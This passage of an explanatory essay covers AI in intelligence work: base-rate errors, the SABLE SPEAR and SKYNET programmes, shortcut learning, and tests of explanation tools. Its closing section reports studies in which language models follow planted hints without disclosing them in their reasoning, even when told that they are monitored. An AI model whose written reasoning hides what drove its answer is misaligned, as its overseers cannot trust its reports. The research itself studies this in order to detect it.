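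The first two questions can have different answers even when the data are perfect. Suppose analysts study 10,000 roadside stops. A thousand took place in a valley where insurgents operate and mobile coverage is poor. Phones dropped off the network in 800 of these stops, and 5 per cent of the stops involved a bomb, whether or not the phone had dropped off. The other 9,000 stops were on the plain. Phones dropped off in 800 of those too, but none involved a bomb.

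| | Stops | Bombs | Share with a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone off | 1,600 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Phone on | 8,400 | 10 | 0.12% |

A bomb is 21 times as likely at a stop with a silent phone. To find the effect of switching every phone off, the analysts have to keep the mix of valley and plain as it is and average over it:

P(bomb | do(off)) = 0.05 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.005

Switching every phone on gives the same 0.005, so jamming would change nothing. The association exists only because silent phones are common where the bombs are. A network trained on the phone records alone would still learn to give silent phones a high score, and doing so would improve its predictions. The table could not show that the valley explains the pattern, because the counts would be the same if silent phones somehow set off bombs.

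An analyst's report often depends on a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which is the third rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. If she writes that two people buried a device, she implies that the device would not be there if they had driven past.

Pearl wrote that machine learning programs, including deep neural networks, operate "almost entirely in an associational mode". Language models can now discuss causes and counterfactuals in words, so the remark is dated as a description of AI in general. It still applies to scores from a classifier trained on labelled clips or an anomaly detector trained on ordinary footage. Craig Dudley, a division chief at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), quoted the remark in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* in 2021, because Pearl's ladder of causation had helped his team explain to decision-makers what they were getting from an AI project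 named SABLE SPEAR.

### SABLE SPEAR and the criminality index

The project began with Brian Drake, who led a team of DIA analysts studying the global flow of illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. Analysts can estimate cocaine production partly from the amount of land suitable for growing coca. They cannot do this for fentanyl because people can make it almost anywhere, as Drake explained in Defense One's *Military Scientists Harness AI To Fight Synthetic Opioids* (2019). He wanted to map the whole illicit network in near real time, and DIA hired a small Silicon Valley company to attempt it. The analysts expected to struggle with the language of AI, so they borrowed two data scientists from NGA to explain it.

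DIA gave the company one requirement, to reveal the networks that distribute illicit fentanyl. It offered some advice about useful data and typical patterns, but otherwise restricted the company to open sources. By August 2019 the project was taking in 43 million websites, eight million bills of lading (receipts for cargo), a billion satellite images and about 20 other sources. DIA also told the company to show its work, to the standard analysts must meet when citing evidence in a finished report.

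Four months later the company presented its first findings, which Dudley calls "profound". It had identified twice as many companies engaged in illicit activity as the analysts had, five times as many people and ten times as many illicit activities. It had also found relevant variables that the analysts would probably never have thought of.

Drake described two of the project's clues to Defense One. Web developers tend to reuse the same combination of tools, so similar code can connect five sites that appear unrelated. Drake also considered it a "strong indicator of denial and deception" if satellite images showed a vacant field at a business address. But five sites may share a developer without sharing an owner, and a company's address may be out of date or mistyped. How strongly a vacant field suggests deception depends on how often honest companies have such an address on record, and neither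 man gives that figure.

The percentages need similar care, because they count everything the company identified, whether or not it was right. The analysts judged some of the entities to be false positives, and their feedback helped correct the program, but Dudley does not say how many there were. If the analysts had found 100 people, all of them traffickers, and the company had found 500, an error rate of 80 per cent would mean that the company had found no more real traffickers than the analysts. The true rate may have been far lower, but the headline figures are compatible with either.

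The instruction to show its work was more useful than the percentages. The company presented the evidence behind its correlations, so analysts could examine an advertisement or a shipping record themselves and reject the match without understanding the algorithm. Fortune (2024) later reported that the company had also used generative AI to summarize evidence for potential criminal cases, which saved many hours, but somebody had to check the summaries against the records.

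In a later phase, the team ranked entities by a "criminality index". An entity's score rose with the number of illicit acts the system associated with it, so a person who posted 30 advertisements for fentanyl ranked above one who posted four. The score also rose with the number of different offences, such as selling fentanyl, cocaine and counterfeit documents.

A count of this kind is a poor measure of guilt, because repeated observations add to the evidence in full only if they are independent. Suppose a real trafficker is three times as likely to post a given advertisement as a swindler who takes the money and ships nothing. Four independent advertisements would multiply the odds that the poster is a real trafficker by 3⁴, or 81. If a program copied one advertisement to four sites, the factor would stay near 3, because the last three copies would add almost no evidence. An index that counts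 advertisements rises by the same amount in both cases. It also scores people higher if they are more visible online, so a careless small dealer who posts thirty advertisements may rank above the chemist who supplies him and posts none.

In fairness to DIA, an advertisement for fentanyl is much closer to proof than a pattern of travel or phone calls. Posting one may itself be a crime, and anyone can read it. But Dudley writes that the index set priorities for "validation and arrest", not for extensive investigation. Protection against mistaken arrests then depends almost entirely on how thorough the validation is.

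Dudley hoped to reach the second rung by deleting an entity from the mapped network and predicting the effect from earlier cases in which a similar entity had left a similar network. Those cases are still observations, and they could mislead anyone planning an arrest. If the earlier suppliers retired, for example, they may have arranged successors, which an arrested supplier may not have done. Dudley notes that Pearl allows that observations can answer questions about intervention if someone has a strong and accurate causal model. That model has to contain assumptions that the correlations cannot supply, such as what makes suppliers leave.

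### Why most alerts about a rare threat are false

Drake said in 2019 that his team was producing more targets than its law enforcement partners could act on. How useful those targets are depends on what share of them were correctly identified. When the threat is rare, that share is usually small, even if the detector is good.

Suppose a system scores 1,000,000 vehicle tracks, of which 100 are threats. It catches 90 per cent of the threats and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other tracks.

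| | Real threats | Not threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 alerts, 90 (0.89 per cent) are correct. An analyst would see about 111 false alerts for every correct one. If each alert took five minutes to check, checking them all would take 841 hours, or 21 working weeks.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. With a base rate p, a detection rate s and a false alarm rate f,

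P(threat | alert) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The result surprises people because 1 per cent sounds small, but it is 1 per cent of 999,900 harmless tracks, which outnumber the threats by almost ten thousand to one. Overall accuracy hides the problem. This system classifies about 99 per cent of all tracks correctly, while a system that never issued an alert would classify 99.99 per cent correctly.

The alert is useful because it raises the chance that a given track is a threat from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. That is high enough to justify replaying the clip, but far too low to justify firing on a truck.

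The same arithmetic applies to the score, so 0.87 can mean much less than an 87 per cent chance of a bomb. Suppose the developers trained the network on equal numbers of threats and harmless clips, and 87 per cent of the clips in that mix that scored 0.87 were threats. The odds of a threat at that score are then 0.87 to 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1. On a road where only one stop in 10,000 involves a bomb, these odds have to be multiplied by 1/9,999, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 1,500. An analyst who knows neither the training mix nor the local base rate can use the score to decide which clip to watch first, but not to estimate how likely a bomb is.

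Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.009 per cent would make half of the alerts correct, if the system could still catch 90 per cent of the threats. In practice, raising the threshold usually makes the system miss more threats. Searching a narrower group also increases the share of correct alerts, without any change to the detector. Among 1,000 tracks near a known bomb workshop, of which 10 are threats, the system would produce 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones.

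A second source can help just as much. If a different sensor with the same error rates checked the 10,089 alerts, it would flag 81 of the real threats and about 100 of the false ones, so 45 per cent of the alerts flagged by both sensors would be right. This works only if the two sensors' errors are unrelated. If both tend to classify night-time repairs as bomb-laying, the second will flag the water pipe repair as readily as the first.

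### SKYNET and the journalist

The NSA's June 2012 slide presentation *SKYNET*, leaked by former contractor Edward Snowden, describes an experiment with this kind of search on about 55 million phones in Pakistan. The NSA wanted to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It had the phone identifiers of seven known couriers and looked for other phones that behaved similarly, without following the couriers' own calls from contact to contact.

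SKYNET's main classifier was a random forest, not a deep neural network. A random forest builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the training data, and averages their predictions. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, so an engineer can read any single tree, although hundreds together are hard to summarise. People could also understand what the inputs meant. The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, lists frequent changes of SIM card or handset, phones that only received calls, overnight trips, and journeys between Peshawar and Lahore. SKYNET's problems therefore come mostly from reasoning by association about a rare group, and replacing the forest with a deep network would not remove them.

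The NSA tested the method by training it on six of the seven couriers and checking whether it could find the one left out, repeating this for each courier in turn. It also drew 100,000 other Pakistani phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. A simple first version measured how similar each phone was to the couriers' average. When its threshold was low enough to catch half of the couriers, it raised false alarms on 20 per cent of the random phones. The random forest cut this to 0.18 per cent, and adding training examples cut it to 0.008 per cent.

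Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, applied the base-rate argument to these figures. They calculated that a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent across 55 million phones would flag 99,000 innocent people. Their figure for the lower rate, 15,000, is based on Pakistan's whole population, most of whom the NSA had not scored; for the 55 million phones, it would be 4,400. If the phones had included those of 100 undiscovered couriers (an invented number, since nobody outside the agency knows the real one), the classifier with the lower rate would have found 50, and about 1 per cent of its alerts would have been right.

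Even these rates are uncertain because they rest on so few cases. With seven couriers, one success or failure changes the detection rate by 14 percentage points, and 0.008 per cent of 100,000 is eight phones. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that the assessment was worthless if the NSA had tested on the records it trained on. The slides describe holding each courier out of the training, which avoids that problem. The test could still overstate the detection rate, because the seven came from a single known group, and a courier from that group probably resembled the other six more than an undiscovered courier elsewhere would. Ball also warned that the model would overlook terrorists who differed from the ones it had learned from.

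The extra training examples had a different weakness. NSA staff searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers they found, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. They therefore counted a phone as a courier's partly because its travel already looked to them like a courier's, so a classifier trained on these examples was bound to give weight to travel.

The slides also report a check on the full 55 million. Of the 500 phones with the highest scores, 21 were already "tasked", or under NSA surveillance. A random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one. The presenters took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The result is evidence that the scores were not random, but it measures agreement with the agency's existing suspicions. If some of the 21 also appeared in the reports that supplied the extra examples, the classifier was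 partly finding phones it had been trained on. There was no comparable evidence for the other 479.

The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A slide identified him as an Al Jazeera employee and a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other senior al-Qaeda figures, and his work required him to travel to such people and phone their associates. Letters from bin Laden's compound show that al-Qaeda's leaders treated him as a journalist they were comfortable with, but worried that the Americans might follow him to them.

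The association was accurate, in that Zaidan's phone probably moved like a courier's. But couriers and reporters make similar journeys for different reasons, and no amount of extra travel data would necessarily distinguish them. The Intercept points out that Zaidan already had a number on a terrorist watch list, so SKYNET probably did not originate the suspicion. The presentation contains no evidence for the designation, and the NSA declined to explain it. Someone reading the slide might have thought that two sources, the list and the classifier, agreed. If the list entry also rested on his contacts and travels, the agency had counted the same evidence twice.

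Grothoff and Porup concede that they do not know what happened after the scoring. Their title raises the possibility of deaths, but neither the slides nor the article connects a SKYNET score to a particular strike.

### Cues that only accompanied the threat

Zaidan's journeys had some connection with al-Qaeda, but a network can also come to rely on a cue whose only link to the threat is that the two appeared together in the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world.

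Training makes shortcuts likely because it strengthens a network's reliance on any cue that improves its scores, whether or not the cue has anything to do with laying bombs. Suppose a faint watermark from one drone unit appears in 95 per cent of the bomb-laying clips and 5 per cent of the others, while the visible movements identify clips correctly only 80 per cent of the time. A network that relied on the watermark would make a quarter as many mistakes in training as one that relied on the movements. In a district where every drone leaves the watermark, or none does, the cue would be useless.

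The most famous example is probably a legend. As lecturers usually tell it, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly on the test pictures but no better than chance in the field, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. The writer Gwern Branwen collected versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. He found that they differ on the weather, the tanks and who ran the project, and he could not trace any of them to a report of the experiment. Researchers did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the 1960s, and the story may have started there. It illustrates this kind of failure but is not evidence that it occurs.

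Good evidence comes from a medical study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained deep networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. They measured the chance that a network would score a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

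The researchers then showed that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every image from the other hospital system, without considering the lungs, scored 0.861 on the pooled test. A separate network could tell which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture. The pneumonia network had learned more than this, because it still did much better than chance in Indiana, where recognising hospitals would not have helped. But a good part of its apparent skill came from how the researchers had assembled the data, and testing it on new images from the same hospitals could not have revealed this.

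Threat data are prone to the same problem. Agencies gather most of their attack footage where they already expect attacks, using the aircraft they send there, and may add harmless examples from elsewhere. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, observed in 2017 that terrorism is a harder problem for machine learning than traffic because it is so rare. When there are few real examples, they are more likely to share an incidental feature, such as the time or place of filming. Developers can mix their sources, match harmless clips to hostile ones by province and hour, and test on footage from a region left out of the training data, but these steps remove only the shortcuts that someone has thought of.

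### Who decides what a threat looks like

If every shortcut were removed, the network would still reproduce its labels, but for relevant reasons. Several critics of military AI think the more serious problem is in the labels.

In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman separates two meanings of accuracy that she believes officials confuse. One is whether a missile hits the designated target, and the other is whether the people there are a legitimate target. Improving the missile helps only with the first. She makes a similar objection to Project Maven, whose staff had labelled 150,000 images by hand in 38 categories. She asks what those categories were and what made a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck". A pickup has visible features, but labelling it as an ISIS truck requires an inference about the people who use it.

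Suchman finds the same step in the thinking behind pattern-of-life analysis. She quotes a presentation by Edwin Tse, a technologist at the defence company Northrop Grumman, on conflicts in which enemies and friends look alike: "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". In practice the system observes movement, because aerial video records movement well. A visit, a delivery and a meeting of plotters may all look like a vehicle stopping at a house for ten minutes. Someone then has to decide which movements count as hostile, and Suchman disputes that these categories already exist in the world for a sensor to find.

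For anomaly detectors, the contested judgement is what counts as normal. In *Governing others*, Aradau and Blanke (2017) argue that security agencies' algorithms now pick out the "other" as an anomaly (a dot away from the rest, a spike in time or an unusual node in a network) rather than as an enemy or someone abnormal. The anomaly need not fit any prior description of a dangerous person. Developers make the judgement about what is normal when they choose the training footage. A family that moves house at night to avoid the heat is anomalous if most of that footage came from a town where people move by day. Aradau and Blanke's later book, *Algorithmic Reason* (2022), extends the argument to the construction of "dangerous others" more generally.

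In *The alibi of AI*, Downey (2025) argues that when people intervene in a targeting system, they tend to widen the definition of a threat instead of questioning it. He draws largely on press investigations of Israeli systems used in Gaza. Lowering a threshold from 0.80 to 0.70, for example, adds suspects without any new facts about them. The list still looks like the output of a calculation, which gives the people who lowered the threshold a kind of alibi.

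The critics are right that testing a network against labels cannot show whether the labels are correct. If annotators marked 100 clips as "suspicious gathering" and 50 of them showed funerals, a network that matched the annotators on every clip would score 100 per cent, yet half of its alerts would be for funerals. Developers could correct those labels if they later learned which gatherings were funerals, but such facts cannot settle a dispute about how a label should be defined. Two people can agree on everything a man did, such as driving a fighter to hospital, and still disagree about whether this makes him a member of an armed group. More footage will not resolve their disagreement, because it is legal and political.

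The problem is much smaller for a label such as "truck" than for "courier-like" or "militant". Suchman's broader conclusion, that there is no technological solution to misidentification in war, seems too strong because some mistakes are about physical facts. A detector that reliably told a shovel from a rifle could save lives, even though it wouldn't change how anyone defines a militant. The critics also say less about analysts who watch video without any software. Those analysts use many of the same categories, with the same prejudices, and write them down less clearly. With software, one choice about what counts as "interesting" travel can affect the scores of 55 million phones, but there is also an exact record of that choice if the agency keeps one.

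### Treating an association as a lead

Many intelligence officers would reply that nobody should read an alert as a verdict. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* gives a legal version of this reply. According to the article, SKYNET probably did not choose targets by itself, and its output was more likely one source among several. In that case, the law of war has no particular reason to treat the output differently from an informant's tip, which can also be wrong. The important question is how much weight decision-makers give it.

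The search for bin Laden supports the reply. According to The Intercept, the CIA used calling patterns to track an al-Qaeda courier and so identify the house where bin Laden was hiding. Officers needed the association only to decide where to look next, not to prove anything about the house. Because they began from a known courier rather than everyone in Pakistan, the base rate was far more favourable. George Danezis, a computer scientist, made the same point about SKYNET. A classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent would mislabel far fewer innocent people if the NSA applied it only to those within two steps of a known suspect.

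On this view, an alert that is right 1 per cent of the time can be good enough to justify five minutes searching the archive, and perhaps another pass by the drone. It would justify a raid only after other evidence had made a threat much more likely. Even surveillance may harm the person under suspicion, as Zaidan's employer pointed out, but mistaken surveillance is easier to correct than a mistaken arrest.

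An alert based on association is only a lead, and it is difficult to keep officers from treating it as more than that. Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, which depends mainly on what they do. A Just Security article warns that reliance on metadata could gradually change this standard, because long use of a system that finds associates of suspects may encourage officers to treat association as enough. The article does not show that this has happened. It is also hard to reconstruct how much weight each officer gave to a score when several analysts and agencies contributed to one decision.

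The number of alerts also weakens the reply. The 10,089 alerts in the earlier example would take 21 weeks to check, and SABLE SPEAR's partners already had more targets than they could handle. An office with a tenth of the time it needs will check a tenth of the alerts properly, or all of them badly. Either way, someone may later mistake an unchecked name on a list for one that passed checking.

The critics' argument about labels also affects what counts as a check. An analyst who confirms a courier alert by finding the phone's owner in reports about couriers may be consulting the same reports the classifier learned from. An independent check would look for something that distinguishes a courier from a journalist, such as whether the owner carried messages or published interviews. This was often possible for SABLE SPEAR, because criminal law defined the offence and an analyst could open the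 advertisement. The pickup alert comes with the clip but not the cue that produced the 0.87, so the analyst cannot be sure whether an informant's report of "men digging at night" adds new evidence or repeats evidence the network had already used.

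## Can explanation tools show the real grounds of an alert?

Explanation methods are meant to show the analyst which cue produced the pickup clip's score of 0.87, using a coloured overlay on the video, a ranked list of inputs or a paragraph of reasons. Researchers have tested these methods for years and found that some identify part of what a network based its result on, while others produce explanations that would look just as convincing if the network had learned nothing.

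*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. This does not depend on whether the explanation makes sense to a person. If the network flagged the pickup because of a watermark left by the drone's camera, a faithful heat map would highlight the watermark, however absurd that looked, and a more sensible-looking map that highlighted the two men would be wrong. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a new kind of heat map, points out that people can mark where a target is in a picture but not the evidence a network relied on, because that is internal to the network.

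### How the tools work

The simplest heat map, or saliency map, uses the gradient of the score S with respect to each pixel:

Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the score would change if pixel i became slightly brighter. The software computes this rate for every pixel and colours the pixels where it is largest.

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it can understate a decisive cue. In the earlier toy network, a clip with a night stop, loitering and a heat source scores 0.95. The gradient for loitering is only 0.18, because the score is so near its ceiling that small changes hardly affect it. Yet removing the loitering would cut the score by 0.68, to 0.27. A method called integrated gradients addresses this by gradually changing a baseline, such as a black frame, into the real frame and adding up the gradients along the way. Another method, Grad-CAM, takes its gradients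 at a late layer, where the picture has become a coarse grid, so it highlights regions instead of single pixels.

LIME fits a simple model around one case. It hides random combinations of patches or words, records the network's score for each altered version, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the versions closest to the original counting most. The weights are the explanation. Suppose LIME tries four versions of the toy clip, all without a heat source, covering every combination of the night stop and the loitering. The network gives 0.73 when both cues are present and 0.27 otherwise. If all four versions count equally, the fitted sum gives each cue a weight of 0.23. It predicts a score of 0.38 for a night stop without loitering, where the network gives 0.27, because a plain sum cannot express that the two cues matter only together.

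SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it jointly. For p inputs, the share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S keep their real values and the others take values from a baseline, often the training data. With two inputs, the formula reduces to

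φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

Input 1 is the night stop and input 2 is the loitering. Neither occurs in the baseline. Then φ₁ = ½(0.27 − 0.27) + ½(0.73 − 0.27) = 0.23, and φ₂ is the same. The shares add up to 0.46, the whole difference between the alert and the baseline.

Changing the baseline changes the explanation. On a market road where somebody is always loitering, a sensible baseline would include loitering. The explanation then assigns the full 0.46 to the night stop and nothing to the loitering, although the network, the clip and the score are the same. An analyst who sees only the ranking cannot tell which baseline was used.

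Example-based methods show the analyst clips from the training data. One version uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected the result. This could help her notice that the network had matched the pickup to clips of road repairs, but she would still have to guess which features the network had used to match them.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have prevented the alert. For the toy clip, that change could be removing either cue. For real video, the smallest change that brings the score below the threshold may be a faint speckle across the frame. An explanation that reports this speckle is accurate about the network but doesn't help an analyst.

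Probes test what information a network's internal activity contains. A researcher collects inputs with and without a concept, such as a shovel, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart using the activity in one layer. Concept activation methods go further and measure whether pushing that activity towards "shovel" raises the score. A probe alone shows only that information about shovels is present, not that the network used it for this alert.

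### Heat maps of scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, working back from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. A network with scrambled weights recognises nothing, so a map that shows what the network learned to rely on should change.

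Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomized parts of the network. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the layers, stayed the same however much of the network they randomized. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions no longer matched the original.

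In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. Some of its maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations. Similarly, in the pickup clip, a method that mostly traces edges would neatly outline the truck and the two men, which would probably reassure the analyst.

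Later research has been less critical of particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the images used. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Failing the original test therefore does not show that a method is always uninformative. The original point that a good-looking map is weak evidence has held up, and researchers still use the checks.

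### What happens when the highlighted pixels go

A more direct test is to delete the pixels a map ranks highest and measure how the score changes. If the map is faithful, the score should fall faster than it does with random deletions.

Heat maps can do well on tests of whether they highlight what a network relies on. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) describes a hand-sign classifier tested on 200 images. Deleting pixels in the order of importance given by Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, lowered the predicted class's probability about 2.6 times as fast as deleting them at random. The maps also changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions mattered to that network.

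However, its maps were coarse. Each cell covered a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, too large to separate the edges of individual fingers. At the resolution DARPA expected of aerial video, a cell would cover between three and five metres of road and could contain both men, the shovel and the hole. The analyst might usefully learn from the map that the verge mattered and the truck did not, but not what about the verge mattered.

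The deletion test can itself mislead, because blacking out part of a frame produces a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, describes how earlier researchers tried to avoid this problem by retraining the network after deleting the highlighted pixels. In their test, several popular explanation methods ranked pixels little better than chance. Results also vary with how many pixels the tester removes at once and what replaces them.

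Different measures of faithfulness can also disagree. Two common ones are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines as the drop in score after removing the top-ranked features and the drop after keeping only those features. Suppose the toy clip with all three cues has two candidate explanations, "loitering" and "loitering at a night stop". Removing the cues named in either explanation cuts the score from 0.95 to 0.27, so the two are equal on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the named cues gives a score of 0.27 for the first and 0.73 for the second, so the second is much better on sufficiency. A contractor who advertises "faithful" explanations should therefore have to name the measure used.

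### Cues nobody thought to look for

Agencies most need these tools to warn them when a network relies on something irrelevant. In a well-known success, "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, used the tool to show that an image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. The error was easy to recognise because anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined how far such successes extend. They planted a cue in one category of training images so that they knew what the network relied on. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and the cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as defective only if adding the cue to images from other categories switched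 its answer to the cue's category more than 85 per cent of the time.

On images that contained the tag, heat maps from defective networks did highlight it. Their visual similarity to an ideal map, with only the tag lit up, ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, where 1 is identical. But maps from healthy networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.41 to 0.81 against the same ideal. An inspector who saw the tag light up would therefore have learned little about whether the network used it. All the heat-map methods failed on the blurred background, which has no outline to highlight.

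The methods did worse when the inspector did not know what to look for and examined only ordinary images without the cue. None reliably revealed the defect, including rankings of training examples and concept probes, which can test only concepts that somebody has thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this for some explanation methods, by comparing explanations from defective and healthy networks. Such a comparison may reveal a difference that an inspector would miss by eye. But an agency that has only the network it bought has no healthy version to compare it with.

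In the case of the drone watermark, a heat map is most useful to someone who already suspects watermarks. She can collect clips with and without them and see whether the map and, more importantly, the score change. This is a useful way to test for known shortcuts, but it cannot rule out unknown ones.

### A limit on dividing up the score

Someone can deliberately make an explanation misleading, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated for those two tools. Explanations can also mislead without anyone intending it, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit of this kind.

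The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the contribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their users often see as an advantage.

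Suppose a network scores clips only by the minutes of digging. Four minutes scores 0.87 and the baseline, no digging, scores 0.27, so completeness requires the contribution of digging to be 0.60. This contribution depends only on the scores at zero and four minutes, so an analyst cannot infer from it that more digging would raise the score. Six minutes might score 0.95, or it might score 0.40 if the network has learned that long digging means a road crew.

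The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the input can vary continuously near the case in question, that the baseline includes values some distance away, and that the family of models is flexible enough to bend freely outside the neighbourhood of the case. Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition. Then, for any local behaviour and any contribution, some model in the family has both. A rule that uses only the contribution to tell rising scores from falling ones must satisfy

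specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two terms are its worst-case rates of correctly recognising each behaviour. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no such rule can beat that trade-off.

This may be a worst case that real training doesn't produce, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and used explanation methods to predict how changing one input would affect the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Simple gradients and LIME could do better on tables of data, but on images every method was near chance. The image test concerned single pixels, so it doesn't contradict Grad-CAM's success with whole regions. For tables, the results are a strong reason not to read a SHAP value as a prediction of how the output would change if the phone had made fewer overnight trips.

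Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest a way to get around this problem by running the model again with the input changed. If the analyst wants to know whether the hour mattered, somebody can alter the recorded hour and see whether the score changes.

Newer work supports that advice. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds odd behaviour in language models and edits the prompts to discover what causes it. In one case, a model asked to explain a computer script misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30, which strongly suggests that the original names caused the error. A full investigation cost about one or two dollars.

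They then gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders and the plain-text descriptions developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The agent had to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools made it more accurate than it was from the conversation alone. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but among edits that did change the behaviour, the plain-text descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases. The agent had to infer the cause from the two appearing together, much as the analyst does with an alert. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but they seem to be weaker on behaviours that arose without deliberate training.

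Rerunning the network on an edited input works best for records and text, where software can change the hour or delete a town's name and leave the rest intact. Video is harder to edit convincingly, since removing a shovel may leave a smudge that the network also responds to.

### Written reasons

Language models are the most readable of these systems because they can write out their reasons. Many now produce a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues that this reasoning is faithful only if information passes from the prompt through the written steps to the answer. If information can also pass directly from the prompt to the answer, the steps may read like the grounds for the answer without having determined it.

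The usual test plants a misleading hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. When the model follows the hint, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Size mattered less than how the developers had trained the model. The exact figures are uncertain because three automatic methods of judging the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

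The analyst may see even less than these figures suggest, since products often show the answer and hide the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning with the answer in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. Words connected with the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in neither in another 11.8 per cent. The method counts keywords, so it cannot distinguish mentioning a hint from admitting to relying on it. Even so, an agency that buys a triage model would be wise to insist on receiving the full reasoning.

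In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a test closer to intelligence work than hints in exam questions. They hid cues to a person's preferences in material such as emails and browser histories, which reached the model either in the user's message or through a software tool, and either as a summary or as raw text. Fifteen models answered questions on which they had taken no firm position without the cue. When an answer followed the person's preference, the model's reasoning was less likely to include a decision to tailor it if the cue came through a tool rather than the user's message, or as raw text rather than a summary. This was true of all 15 models, though the difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them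 disclose the tailoring more often.

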